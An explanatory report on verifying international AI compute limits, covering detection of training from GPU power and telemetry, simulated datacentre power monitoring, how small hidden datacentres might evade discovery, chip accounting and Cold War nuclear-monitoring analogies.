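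Training and inference may also differ in average power. A 2023 study of Microsoft's Azure cloud by Patel and colleagues found that inference used less power on average, according to Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). An inspector would struggle to use that difference at an unfamiliar site, where a low reading could equally mean that some chips are idle.

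Researchers had used power readings to identify programs on supercomputers before the question arose for AI. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) cites three such studies, by Copos and Peisert (2020), Köhler and colleagues (2021) and Karimi and colleagues (2024). All three assume that the operator isn't trying to hide anything.

### Tests on single chips

The most direct test on AI work used a current probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second samples. The chip was training one of 17 open language models in 510 samples, running one in 170, and doing non-AI work or nothing in the other 250. A statistical classifier sorted the samples into these three groups with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models not used to build it.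 The researchers ran all the work themselves, so the test covered only a cooperative operator.

The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, the part of each training step in which the chip changes the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this part more than calculation speed does, so the power dips briefly. Every power sample recorded during training included at least one complete update. If a large run took 10 seconds per step, about half of all five-second samples would miss the update, and an inspector would have to record for longer.

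This dip differs from the swing a building meter would look for. A single chip never has to wait for others, and on one A100 the power varied with the training steps by only a few watts out of about 370. So a probe's success on one chip is little evidence that a meter on a whole building would work.

Rahman and Tajdari read nine signals, including power, temperature and memory use, from counters built into the chips rather than from an external probe. Their 1,404 runs covered nine types of Nvidia chip, with up to eight chips working together. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. When they left any one type of chip out of the data used to build the classifier, its accuracy on that type was still above 99 per cent, although these tests did not include disguised work. This is encouraging for an inspector who faces unfamiliar hardware. But the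 operator's software normally reads the counters and could report false values. Preventing this would require tamper-resistant hardware that, according to Kimpson and colleagues, does not yet exist.

Rahman and Tajdari also argue from physics that power can serve as evidence. Training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much calculation as running the model on it, and they argue that rescheduling cannot remove this difference. The argument works if the inspector knows how much text the chip processed, which a power meter doesn't record. A chip that ran the model on three times as much text would use about the same energy. Average power is also only a rough guide to the amount of computing.

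### False alarms and unfamiliar work

Even a classifier with 98 per cent accuracy would raise many false alarms if an inspector used it to watch thousands of chips all day. The counter-based classifier wrongly labelled 3 per cent of other work as training. If it made a decision every 30 seconds and its errors were evenly spread, it would raise about 88 false alarms per chip per day. An inspector would have to combine many readings before acting on them.

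Kimpson did this with a probe on one H200, by raising an alarm only when at least three of five successive five-second windows looked abnormal. The monitor compared the current with earlier recordings of the work that the operator had declared and flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of training. The recordings totalled 23.4 hours, and the AI work used a small model of 168 million parameters. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training mixed into declared inference, typically within three seconds.

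It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One event is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. A large training run should trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once, so an inspector could disregard isolated ones.

The comparison depends on complete recordings of the permitted work. When the recordings left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. These false alarms make the mistake obvious. In another version, recordings of idle time were used to set the alarm threshold but left out of the description of normal work. The threshold then rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 training episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work. Inspectors could guard against this mistake by occasionally running a known training job to see whether the alarm goes off.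 The faulty monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of such training, while the working one flagged all of it.

### A simulated building

An inspector is more likely to get a meter on the building's supply than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham had no measurements from a real building, so they simulated one in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). In their model, a training run repeats its cycle between 0.5 and 1.5 times per second and typically draws about 30 per cent less power during communication. Eight smaller training jobs run in the background. The comparison case replaces the main run with inference and keeps the same background jobs.

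The rhythm of a real training run drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or their connections are congested. A test for one fixed frequency can therefore easily miss a run. In the simulation, it detected 98 per cent of runs with a steady rhythm but only 59 per cent when the rhythm drifted by about 0.1 Hz.

Kimpson and colleagues instead borrowed a method that physicists use to search for gravitational waves. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each and measures how strong each frequency is in every frame. It then looks for a path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies without jumping about. The score of the best path is

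$$V = \frac{1}{N}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_{k_j,j} - \sum_{j=2}^{N}\left|k_j-k_{j-1}\right|\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of frames, $k_j$ is the frequency chosen in frame $j$ (counted in steps of 0.0625 Hz), and $L_{k_j,j}$ is the logarithm of that frequency's strength relative to the median in the same frame. The second sum is the penalty for changing frequency. A drifting rhythm scores highly because the path can follow it, while the irregular variation of inference offers no steady path.

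This tracker found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute windows. Checking every window separately would produce about three false alarms a day. When Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence over each day, they got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. The tracker found far fewer runs with slower meters, only 33 per cent at one reading per second.

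These results depend on how accurate the simulation is. The model of training is based on published measurements, but nobody outside the companies could check it against a full facility. Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and did not compare it with measured power. The tracker also searches only between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, while Choukse and colleagues report that some training jobs take tens of seconds per cycle. An inspector could search lower frequencies but would need to use longer frames.

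### From a rhythm to a violation

Even a correct detection shows only that something at the site has a regular rhythm. Servers that only read long prompts might produce one, and so might servers running a model on a large batch of stored questions. The power controller of the A100 in the study also oscillated at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. Astronomers deal with similar interference by listing the frequencies their own instruments produce. An inspector could make such a list for each data centre, but would need access to the hardware.

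A bigger difficulty is that most proposed limits would allow some training. The tracker would also detect permitted training jobs, and it cannot measure how large a model is or how much computing has gone into it. A site permitted to adjust existing models could show the power pattern of training every day without breaking any rule.

### Reinforcement learning

Most of the computing in reinforcement learning can go into producing the model's attempts at a task, which is inference. An inspector who correctly identified inference from power readings could therefore still wrongly conclude that the work was not part of training.

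Suppose a 100 MW training run uses 80 per cent of its power to have the model attempt tasks and 20 per cent to update the model, on separate groups of chips. The first 80 MW would look much like a service for users, and an inspector who counted only the other 20 MW would underestimate the run by a factor of five. The updates might still be detectable, since the tracker in the simulation found every run even when the main training job made up only 20 per cent of the AI load. But that job had the steady rhythm of ordinary training, so the result may not apply here.

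If the same chips alternate between attempts and updates, the rhythm appears only during the updates. With four minutes of attempts followed by one minute of updates, only about a fifth of the tracker's frames would contain it, and the average score would fall accordingly. A load that stays steady day and night could hint at training, since attempts don't depend on when users are awake. But a company that processes stored documents overnight would also have a steady load.

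None of the four AI tests described here lists reinforcement learning among its training runs, so their accuracy figures don't apply to it. A rule that covers reinforcement learning would have to count the attempts as part of training, and an inspector would need evidence of where the outputs went, which power readings can't provide.

### Smoothing for the grid

Power companies want the swings removed to protect the grid. Long transmission lines and neighbouring generators tend to oscillate at frequencies of up to about 2.5 Hz, and a load that swings at the same frequency can build up those oscillations until equipment fails. Power plants also respond slowly and, according to NVIDIA, can take between one and 90 minutes to adjust to a sudden rise in demand. Choukse and colleagues give an example of a utility rule that limits swings at frequencies between 0.1 and 20 Hz. The tracker's whole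 search range lies inside that band, so an honest operator could erase the evidence by complying with its electricity contract.

Operators can smooth the load in several ways:

- Software can give the chips pointless calculations to do during the pauses. Choukse and colleagues built a version that slowed training by less than 5 per cent. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that similar software "completely mitigated" the training pulses on a large cluster.
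- Nvidia's GB200 has a setting that keeps each chip's power above a chosen minimum. The highest minimum is 90 per cent of rated power, which raised energy use by 10.5 per cent in a simulation. Brief peaks can still reach 110 per cent, so some variation remains.
- Batteries in the racks can charge during the pauses and discharge while the chips calculate. This wastes much less energy but requires extra equipment.

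*EasyRider* uses storage of this kind to spread sudden changes in power over 30 seconds or more. If it worked like a 30-second average, about 1 per cent or less of a one-second swing would reach the grid, according to the formula given earlier.

An inspector could get around a battery by placing the meter between it and the chips. Kimpson and colleagues also suggest metering the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. But if the batteries are in the racks, every rack would need its own meter. Moving the meter wouldn't counter pointless calculations or a minimum power setting, because the chips themselves use the extra electricity. A probe on a single chip might still detect the optimiser update, but the two studies that used such a probe tested an H200, which predates the GB200's smoothing feature.

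### What the proposals expect of power readings

In the compute accounting that Baker and colleagues propose, a power meter only helps check declared work and doesn't have to identify training on its own. They say that suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures still need to be developed. According to Kimpson, they would record the signatures of permitted work on the inspector's own hardware, so these would have to match the signatures of the operator's chips. Kimpson's test avoided this problem by recording both sets on the same chip.

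*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls classifying chip activity from measures such as power "likely difficult" when the opponent is a well-resourced state. According to the paper, the task is more feasible if the inspector gets temporary access to the operator's code, which would provide correctly labelled examples from the same machines.

Lennart Heim, a co-author of Baker's paper, also worked on a 2024 proposal that relies on cloud companies. As Rahman and Tajdari describe it, those companies would keep records of their customers' computing, verify them and sometimes enforce the rules. A customer who rents chips doesn't control the underlying machine, so the cloud company can have some confidence in the machine's counters. This makes monitoring easier under domestic law than under a treaty, where the party under suspicion may own the machines.

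In all four AI tests, researchers also tried to deceive the detector, and in each test at least one method made it miss much of the training, though often the deception also made computing or learning less efficient. None of the tests used an external meter on a working cluster of many chips. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on such a cluster, but did not have the hardware when they published their simulation.

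## How large a data centre could go unnoticed?

Power meters and current probes are no help with an undeclared data centre until someone finds the building. A smaller site is harder to find because it resembles more ordinary buildings.

In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory split the enforcement of a limit on AI chips into three jobs: getting new chips into monitored sites, keeping monitored chips within the rules, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the third to fail first as sites get smaller. They think other states would notice most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to hide them, but they cannot rule out that a site of 10,000 to 100,000 would escape notice if somebody did.

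### From 100,000 chips to 100

The table compares four sizes of facility. The last column assumes that each H100-equivalent has a peak speed of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s and achieves 40 per cent of it.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What it resembles | Time to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Many cooling towers or large chillers | Heavy industry, large cryptocurrency mine | 3 days |
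| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Small building with far too much cooling | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospital, hotel, supermarket | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few small air-conditioning units | Shipping container, shop | 8 years |

The power figures follow Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of 10 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents, which suits recent chips better than actual H100s.

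A 10 MW data centre is recognisable because it has more cooling equipment than is normal for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into about 2,000 square metres, and that cooling towers and water-cooled plants of the relevant kind make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In a US government survey of commercial buildings, 43 per cent of those larger than about 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of the rest did. A cooling tower on a small building is therefore unusual, but there could still be many of them, since 3 per cent of a million buildings is 30,000, and factories have cooling towers too. An analyst would still have to estimate how much heat the equipment could remove.

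Suppliers' standard designs for a 1 MW data centre use air-cooled chillers and no cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes, and the same kind sit on the roofs of hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings have central chillers, but those buildings contain 19 per cent of the floor space, so chillers are common on large buildings.

An entire 0.1 MW facility fits in a 12-metre container with two to six cooling units, whose outdoor parts look like ordinary air conditioning. About 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have packaged units of this type. Photographs from drones or aircraft would show more detail than satellite images, but this helps little if the exterior has no distinctive features. The state being watched can also refuse to let aircraft fly over.

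Power records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A computing site can draw nearly the same power day and night, which most commercial buildings do not. But smelters, chip factories and paper mills also run around the clock and can draw 10 MW. At 1 MW, the searcher has to distinguish data centres from cold stores, telephone exchanges and large hospitals. A steady load of 0.1 MW would attract no attention among the millions of mid-sized commercial customers in the United States.

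The smallest sites matter less on their own because they are slow, as the last column of the table shows. One container would take eight years to do the calculation that a 10 MW site does in a month. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents is more worrying because it could finish the same calculation in under a year and looks like many ordinary buildings.

### The evidence for 10 MW

Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW boundary on one study as well as on this reasoning about equipment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published an image classifier that judges whether a satellite picture shows a data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the classifier recognised every site above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

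Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites were above 10 MW, how the classifier reached its decisions, or how often it mistook other buildings for data centres. If there were 10 sites above 10 MW and the classifier found all of them, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). If it found all of 30, the rate could be as low as 90 per cent. The four misses out of four small sites are even weaker evidence, since a classifier that finds half of all small sites could also miss four in a row.

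The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it is unclear whether the classifier would have found one of 5 MW. The 10 MW figure is a convenient round number in a range with no results. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a single analysis is enough to show that detection is possible at 10 MW, but not to establish the smallest detectable site. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that do not appear in published research.

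A more serious problem is that finding a data centre in a country is harder than recognising one in a satellite image. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, news story, commercial database or social media post, and only then looks at satellite images. For example, its analysts already had OpenAI's Abilene site in an older database, and another firm reported the Goodnight data centre. As noted earlier, the Federation of American Scientists thinks analysts need leads of this kind.

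According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's map covered an estimated 15 per cent of the AI computing that manufacturers had delivered by November 2025. The other 85 per cent wasn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI, a small research organisation, had concentrated on large sites that it could check from public sources and was still expanding its search. An intelligence agency would have more resources, but it would also face operators who no longer announced their sites, whereas Epoch AI was studying a fairly open industry.

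More efficient chips will also let a site of the same power hold more computing. If efficiency improves by the 40 per cent a year given earlier, a 10 MW site could hold about 54,000 H100-equivalents after five years and would look about the same from above.

### How many places look similar?

Large data centres are few enough for a state to examine them one by one. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in *Compute at Scale* (2023) that the world had about 100 with a capacity above 100 MW. They started from 67 large sites belonging to American cloud companies and assumed that China had half as many. As a check, they reasoned that sites above 100 MW probably accounted for no more than half of the roughly 45 GW that all data centres drew. If these sites averaged 200 MW of capacity and used half of it, there could be at most about 225 of them.

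Smaller data centres are much more common. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Pilz and Heim estimated that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and gave that range a 70 per cent chance of containing the true figure. They estimated that there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. They thought the count above 10 MW was probably too low because it left out some Chinese sites and some that companies run for their own use.

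All of these estimates are now old. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025) found that the largest cloud and internet companies had 1,136 large data centres at the end of 2024, twice as many as five years earlier. Some of these may be below 10 MW, and the figure excludes smaller companies, but the number above 10 MW could well exceed the top of the 2023 range by now.

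Most data centres do little or no AI work. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite a 2024 estimate that AI accounted for less than 20 per cent of the electricity used by data centres. A search that correctly identified every data centre would therefore find many buildings full of ordinary servers. Some would belong to governments that did not want foreign inspectors inside.

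Cryptocurrency mines, which run day and night and need heavy cooling, are the closest match for a large AI site. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW each, as much as an AI site with 75,000 H100-equivalents, and the largest draw up to 500 MW. An inspector with the right to enter could visit all 137 and quickly see whether the racks held mining machines or AI chips, but nobody could visit every building with a 1 MW load.

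### What false alarms do to a search

The more similar sites there are, the more accurate a test has to be. Suppose a country has 30,000 candidate sites, about the highest estimate for data centres above 0.1 MW worldwide, and 3 of them are hidden AI facilities. A test detects 90 per cent of hidden facilities and wrongly flags 2 per cent of innocent ones. These rates are invented, but they would be good for a classifier working on unfamiliar buildings.

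The test should flag 2.7 of the 3 hidden sites and about 600 of the 29,997 innocent ones. The chance that any particular flagged site is a hidden facility is

$$P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{3 \times 0.9}{3 \times 0.9 + 29{,}997 \times 0.02} \approx 0.0045$$

or roughly 1 in 220. The test has done something useful, because the chance was 1 in 10,000 before. But a government that accused a rival on this evidence would almost certainly be wrong.

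If investigators applied a second test with the same accuracy, and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would flag 2 per cent of the 600 innocent sites, or about 12. It would also flag 90 per cent of the 2.7 hidden sites, or about 2.4. About one in six of the sites flagged by both tests would then be a real violation, and inspecting all 14 or so would be practical.

The second test also makes investigators more likely to miss a hidden site. Each now has an 81 per cent chance of failing both tests and being caught, so the chance of catching all three falls from 73 to 53 per cent. Investigators more concerned about missing a site could instead inspect every site that either test flagged. They would miss only 1 per cent of hidden sites, but would have to inspect about 1,200 innocent ones.

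The next table keeps the 2 per cent false-alarm rate and changes the number of candidates.

| Candidates | Where the number comes from | Innocent sites flagged by one test | Flagged by two independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | Highest estimate for data centres above 100 MW | 4–5 | Under 1 |
| 1,325 | Highest estimate for data centres above 10 MW | 26 | Under 1 |
| 30,000 | Highest estimate for data centres above 0.1 MW | 600 | 12 |
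| 1,000,000 | Ordinary commercial buildings, as an illustration | 20,000 | 400 |

A mediocre test could therefore be enough in a search for 100 MW sites, but a search for shipping containers would need an extremely good one. The first three rows count only data centres, so the counts would be higher if they included factories and mines that look similar.

### When the operator is hiding

The fall from 600 false alarms to 12 depends on the two tests making unrelated mistakes, and they may not. A supermarket with a lot of refrigeration, for example, has chillers on its roof and draws steady power all night, so an image test and a power test could both flag it for the same reason. If the second test flagged half of the 600 sites instead of 2 per cent, 300 false alarms would remain.

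Deliberate concealment weakens the tests more because it can make them miss the same site. An operator who is hiding a data centre will consider both its appearance and its power records, and anyone with the money and skill to disguise one can probably disguise the other. Koopmanschap and Barten call images and power records independent, since a building that looks normal may still use an abnormal amount of electricity. That is reasonable if the operator isn't trying to avoid detection.

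Suppose that nine operators in ten take no precautions and both tests always find their sites, while the tenth hides well enough to defeat both. Each test still detects 90 per cent of sites, but inspecting everything that either test flags now misses 10 per cent of the sites, rather than the 1 per cent expected if the tests were independent. Under a treaty, the result could be worse, because nearly everyone running an undeclared site would have a reason to hide it. A detection rate measured on ordinary data centres would then be a poor guide to how many of those sites the tests would find. Innocent sites would still set off alarms, so inspectors might visit all 12, find nothing, and be no closer to knowing whether a violation existed.

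#### Disguised, underground and underwater sites

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, James Teague, Ashmita Rajmohan and Yannick Muehlhaeuser compare several ways to hide a data centre. They think one that looks like an ordinary industrial building would be the easiest to create, because deliveries and staff would attract little attention. They rank underground sites next, and consider underwater ones much harder than either.

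Underground sites have no visible data hall, but they still have to release their heat. Agencies already use instruments to look for underground construction, and Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that seismic sensors might pick up the vibration of fans and compressors. Such sensors have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country. Scher and Thiergart add that these methods may not distinguish a data centre from other underground construction.

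The main obstacle under water is maintenance. Teague and colleagues cite the training of Meta's Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Many common repairs require a person to unplug or clean a part, which is extremely difficult inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. Existing underwater projects are also tiny compared with a leading AI site. The Chinese company Highlander's facility near Shanghai, which is only partly submerged, was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

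Teague and colleagues conclude that a state could possibly operate a large underwater site without detection but would struggle to build one unnoticed. The state would need suitable shipyards and vessels that lay power cables, which are few and visible to satellites. Repairs would bring ships back to the same place. A site on land could be easier to detect once running, but its construction would be much less conspicuous. This is a reason to watch for construction as well as for finished sites, though doing so would not help with sites built before monitoring began.

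#### Private power and dispersal

Koopmanschap and Barten consider it fairly simple to keep a data centre of any size out of the utility's records by generating power on site. Policies encouraging data centres to bring their own power, they add, may make on-site generation seem normal. Governments also have experience generating power off the public grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They think a state could covertly supply hundreds of megawatts for distributed training, though not easily.

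Training across multiple sites is becoming practical, so a state could replace one conspicuous data centre with many smaller ones that resemble ordinary buildings. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000, with each cluster drawing about as much power as 5,500 American homes.

But every extra site is another opportunity to be caught. If each of 20 sites has a 10 per cent chance of discovery, and the discoveries are independent, the chance that investigators find at least one is

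$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

The same objection to independence applies here, because one organisation would probably build all 20 sites to one design. If the disguise works at one site, it is likely to work at the others. But a single discovery could reveal the design, the suppliers or the people involved, and so lead investigators to the rest. Splitting a large project among small buildings therefore doesn't by itself make it safe from detection.

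People and money are useful evidence because disguising a building does not hide its staff or its spending. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, and would also use whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence to look for hidden data centres. They caution that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A site with 100 chips may need very few staff, but a large dispersed project needs many people and a lot of equipment, and buying that equipment may leave a financial trail. Evidence from people and money could be more nearly independent of satellite images than power records are, although a state that controls its staff and banks can interfere with it too.

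### What chip records can rule out

Nobody can build a hidden AI cluster without chips, so the number of missing chips limits its size. The reasoning is simple subtraction:

$$H \leq M - V + U$$

Here $H$ is the number of hidden chips, $M$ is the number that manufacturers are known to have made, $V$ is the number whose location and use inspectors have confirmed, and $U$ is an allowance for uncounted production. The estimate does not depend on detecting buildings or power supplies, so the method still works if a state puts its chips underground or spreads them over 100 sites.

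*How to Catch a GPU* applies this to figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They take this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

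A million chips is a very generous upper bound. At 1 kW each, they would draw 1 GW, and a single site of that size would be hard to conceal by any method discussed here. The same chips could instead be split among 100 sites of 10,000 or 1,000 sites of 1,000. Satellite imagery therefore limits the size of a single hidden building much more tightly than chip records do, but chip records may provide the only limit on the total size of a dispersed project.

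The bound also assumes that a chip is safe once investigators know who owns it. That is reasonable for a company renting out computers under domestic law, but in a dispute between states the owner may be working for the violator and could move its chips to an undeclared building. $V$ should therefore include only chips that inspectors have located. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the sites Epoch AI had identified held 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, or about 3 million. If $V$ were 3 million, the bound would be 17 million instead of one million. Declarations and inspections at the start of an agreement would have to close most of that gap.

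Small errors in the production figures also matter. One per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, enough for two clusters of 100,000. A verifier would need the manufacturers' own records, since estimates from company accounts and sales are unlikely to be that accurate.

Smuggling shows that large numbers of chips can already go missing. Epoch AI counts almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in public allegations of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025. That is a quarter of the computing power it estimates China had legally imported or made at home. Many of the allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But most smuggling probably goes unreported, so Epoch AI is almost certain that the true total is higher. The alleged total would be enough for about 30 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, each at the edge of the range in which Clymer's classifier succeeded.

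Future chips should be easier to follow than those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Monitors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. If that worked, hidden sites could contain only chips made before the agreement. Scher and Thiergart recommend putting more effort into following chips than into looking for secret data centres, because a small cluster may be impossible to find reliably. They would still watch for construction. Searching for buildings may be the only way to find chips that left the supply chain before tracking began.

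## What happened when power and heat were used to watch nuclear plants?

During the Cold War, US intelligence agencies wanted to know how much uranium the Soviet Union was enriching for nuclear weapons, at secret sites no American could visit. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form needed for bombs, which makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. The early plants used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors pushed uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. Uranium-235 passed through each barrier slightly more easily because it is lighter. The compressors used so much electricity that a plant's power supply was a good clue to its output.

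### A power grid in a magazine photograph

In 1958 Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had once controlled Boston's electricity network, found a Soviet magazine photograph of the control room for the power grid in the Urals, where the CIA knew of three nuclear sites. A diagram on the wall showed power stations, transmission lines and substations, but a censor had taped over the names and meters. In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Reeves's colleague Henry Lowenhaupt (1967) describes working out what the diagram meant.

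Reeves recognised a hydroelectric station because the pattern of its line connections matched one in a Soviet trade journal. He then identified its neighbours using generator counts from British visitors, reports from returning prisoners of war, and balloon photographs. A Soviet anniversary book gave the length of the first line from a northern power station to Sverdlovsk as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway and arrived instead at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of a diffusion plant. A balloon photograph later showed that the route bypassed the main industrial town on the way, so the northern station had to be supplying the nuclear sites.

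In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the diffusion plant received 1,000 MW, give or take 15 per cent. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the site that July, and the images suggested that his estimate was only about 10 per cent too high, which implies a supply of about 910 MW. This check was also an estimate, since nobody had a meter reading, but it did not depend on the magazine picture. Clouds hid the plutonium site at Kyshtym, so his estimate of 150 MW for the reactor there went unchecked.

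The method should also work for large data centres, which need heavy transmission lines too. It would work less well where a data centre shares its lines with a city or a factory. Reeves needed about eight months and more than 100 Soviet publications to find the power supply of one plant whose location the CIA already knew, so a search for unknown sites would be much slower.

Converting electricity use into an estimate of output was easier for uranium enrichment than it is for computing. Analysts measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000) gives the electricity needs of a diffusion plant as generally 2.3 to 3 megawatt-hours per SWU. At that rate, 910 MW would be enough for 2.7 to 3.5 million SWU a year, though early Soviet plants may have been less efficient.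 The high estimate is 1.3 times the low one, whereas the estimates of computing given earlier for a 10 MW site with H100 chips differed by a factor of five.

### Steam and warm roofs

Zhang and von Hippel asked whether commercial satellites could confirm that a nuclear plant had shut down. The United States, Russia, Britain and France had announced that they no longer made plutonium or highly enriched uranium for weapons, and other countries wanted some assurance before a treaty allowed inspections. Ordinary images might show vapour from an operating plant's cooling towers, and thermal images might show its warm roofs or warm water. The paper brings together images from several sources.

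| Site | Image | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium reactors at Seversk, Russia | US spy satellite, 1.8 m resolution, 1971 | Vapour visible in the working cooling towers |
| Reactors at Ozersk, Russia | Landsat-5 thermal, 120 m, 1987 and 1993 | Discharged water up to 10 and 15 degrees Celsius warmer than the rest of the lake |
| Diffusion plant at Portsmouth, Ohio | Landsat-5 thermal, 1991 and 1994 | Roofs warmer than their surroundings |
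| Diffusion plant at Lanzhou, China | Landsat-5 thermal, 1989 | Roof not detectable |
| The same plant at Lanzhou | IKONOS, 1 m, 2000 | No vapour from the cooling towers, so probably not running |
| Centrifuge plants at Almelo and Gronau, in the Netherlands and Germany | Landsat-5 thermal, 1992 | No convincing signal |

The lack of a heat signal in the 1989 image of Lanzhou is hard to interpret. China had stopped making highly enriched uranium there in 1987, so the plant may have been idle. But its main building was only 60 metres wide, half the width of a Landsat-5 pixel, so the sensor may have missed the heat. The sharper image from 2000 showed that the plant was idle that day, because the cooling towers were visible and had no vapour above them.

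All five plutonium reactors at Ozersk had reportedly shut by the end of 1990, yet the warm area in the lake was larger in 1993 than in 1987. Zhang and von Hippel attribute the heat to reactors that made tritium, another material used in nuclear weapons. An observer who treated warm water as evidence of plutonium production would have wrongly accused Russia of breaking its promise. Similarly, an observer could detect heat from a data centre without knowing what its computers were doing.

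Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, studied Portsmouth more closely, using the plant's own records. Between February 1991 and March 1994, the operator shut down 85 to 90 per cent of the equipment in one of the three main buildings. Bernstein compared two Landsat-5 images from those months. The building's roof was 11.1 degrees warmer than its surroundings in 1991 and 17.7 degrees warmer in 1994, when the building was nearly idle.

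The weather explains much of this odd result. The 1991 image came from a cold, windy day and the 1994 image from a calm, milder one. Bernstein calculates that a 15 mile-per-hour wind could cool the roofs by about 15 degrees, while sunlight could warm them by 10 to 15. Comparing neighbouring buildings in the same image worked better. In 1994, the nearly idle building's roof was 4 degrees cooler than that of a fully working building, compared with 0.6 degrees in 1991. But the supplier's image processing could account for 2 degrees of that difference, so Bernstein did not claim to have detected the shutdown.

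Such comparisons would also suit a data centre with several similar buildings. Roof temperatures would probably be less useful than at Portsmouth, where the air under the ceiling was about 60 degrees, because a data hall has to stay much cooler and most of its heat leaves through separate cooling equipment. Vapour should be a good sign of activity at sites with cooling towers, though not at air-cooled ones such as Abilene. It is less reliable in dry air, so Zhang and von Hippel expected that a shutdown of Israel's desert reactor at Dimona would be hard to confirm.

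Nuclear plants also run for longer without stopping. Making a practical amount of plutonium takes several weeks of continuous operation, and a diffusion plant that makes weapons-grade uranium needs two to three months to reach steady production. Landsat, which returns every 16 days, is unlikely to miss either. An AI training run may also last for months, but its operator can save the model and pause. Stopping for an hour before each Landsat pass would lose less than 0.3 per cent of the computing time, so an observer would need frequent images at times the operator couldn't predict.

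Analysts still use these methods on nuclear sites. Steam has appeared periodically since January 2026 at a Chinese plant for separating plutonium from used fuel, and Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, concludes from this that the plant has probably started up. The steam alone would not show how much plutonium the plant produces.

### Why centrifuges were harder to see

Centrifuges removed much of the signal that analysts had relied on. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall, where a pipe can draw them off. Zhang and von Hippel put its energy use at 100 to 300 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit (SWU), roughly a tenth of what diffusion needs. Bernstein adds that a centrifuge plant's roof is about a tenth the size of a diffusion plant's for the same capacity.

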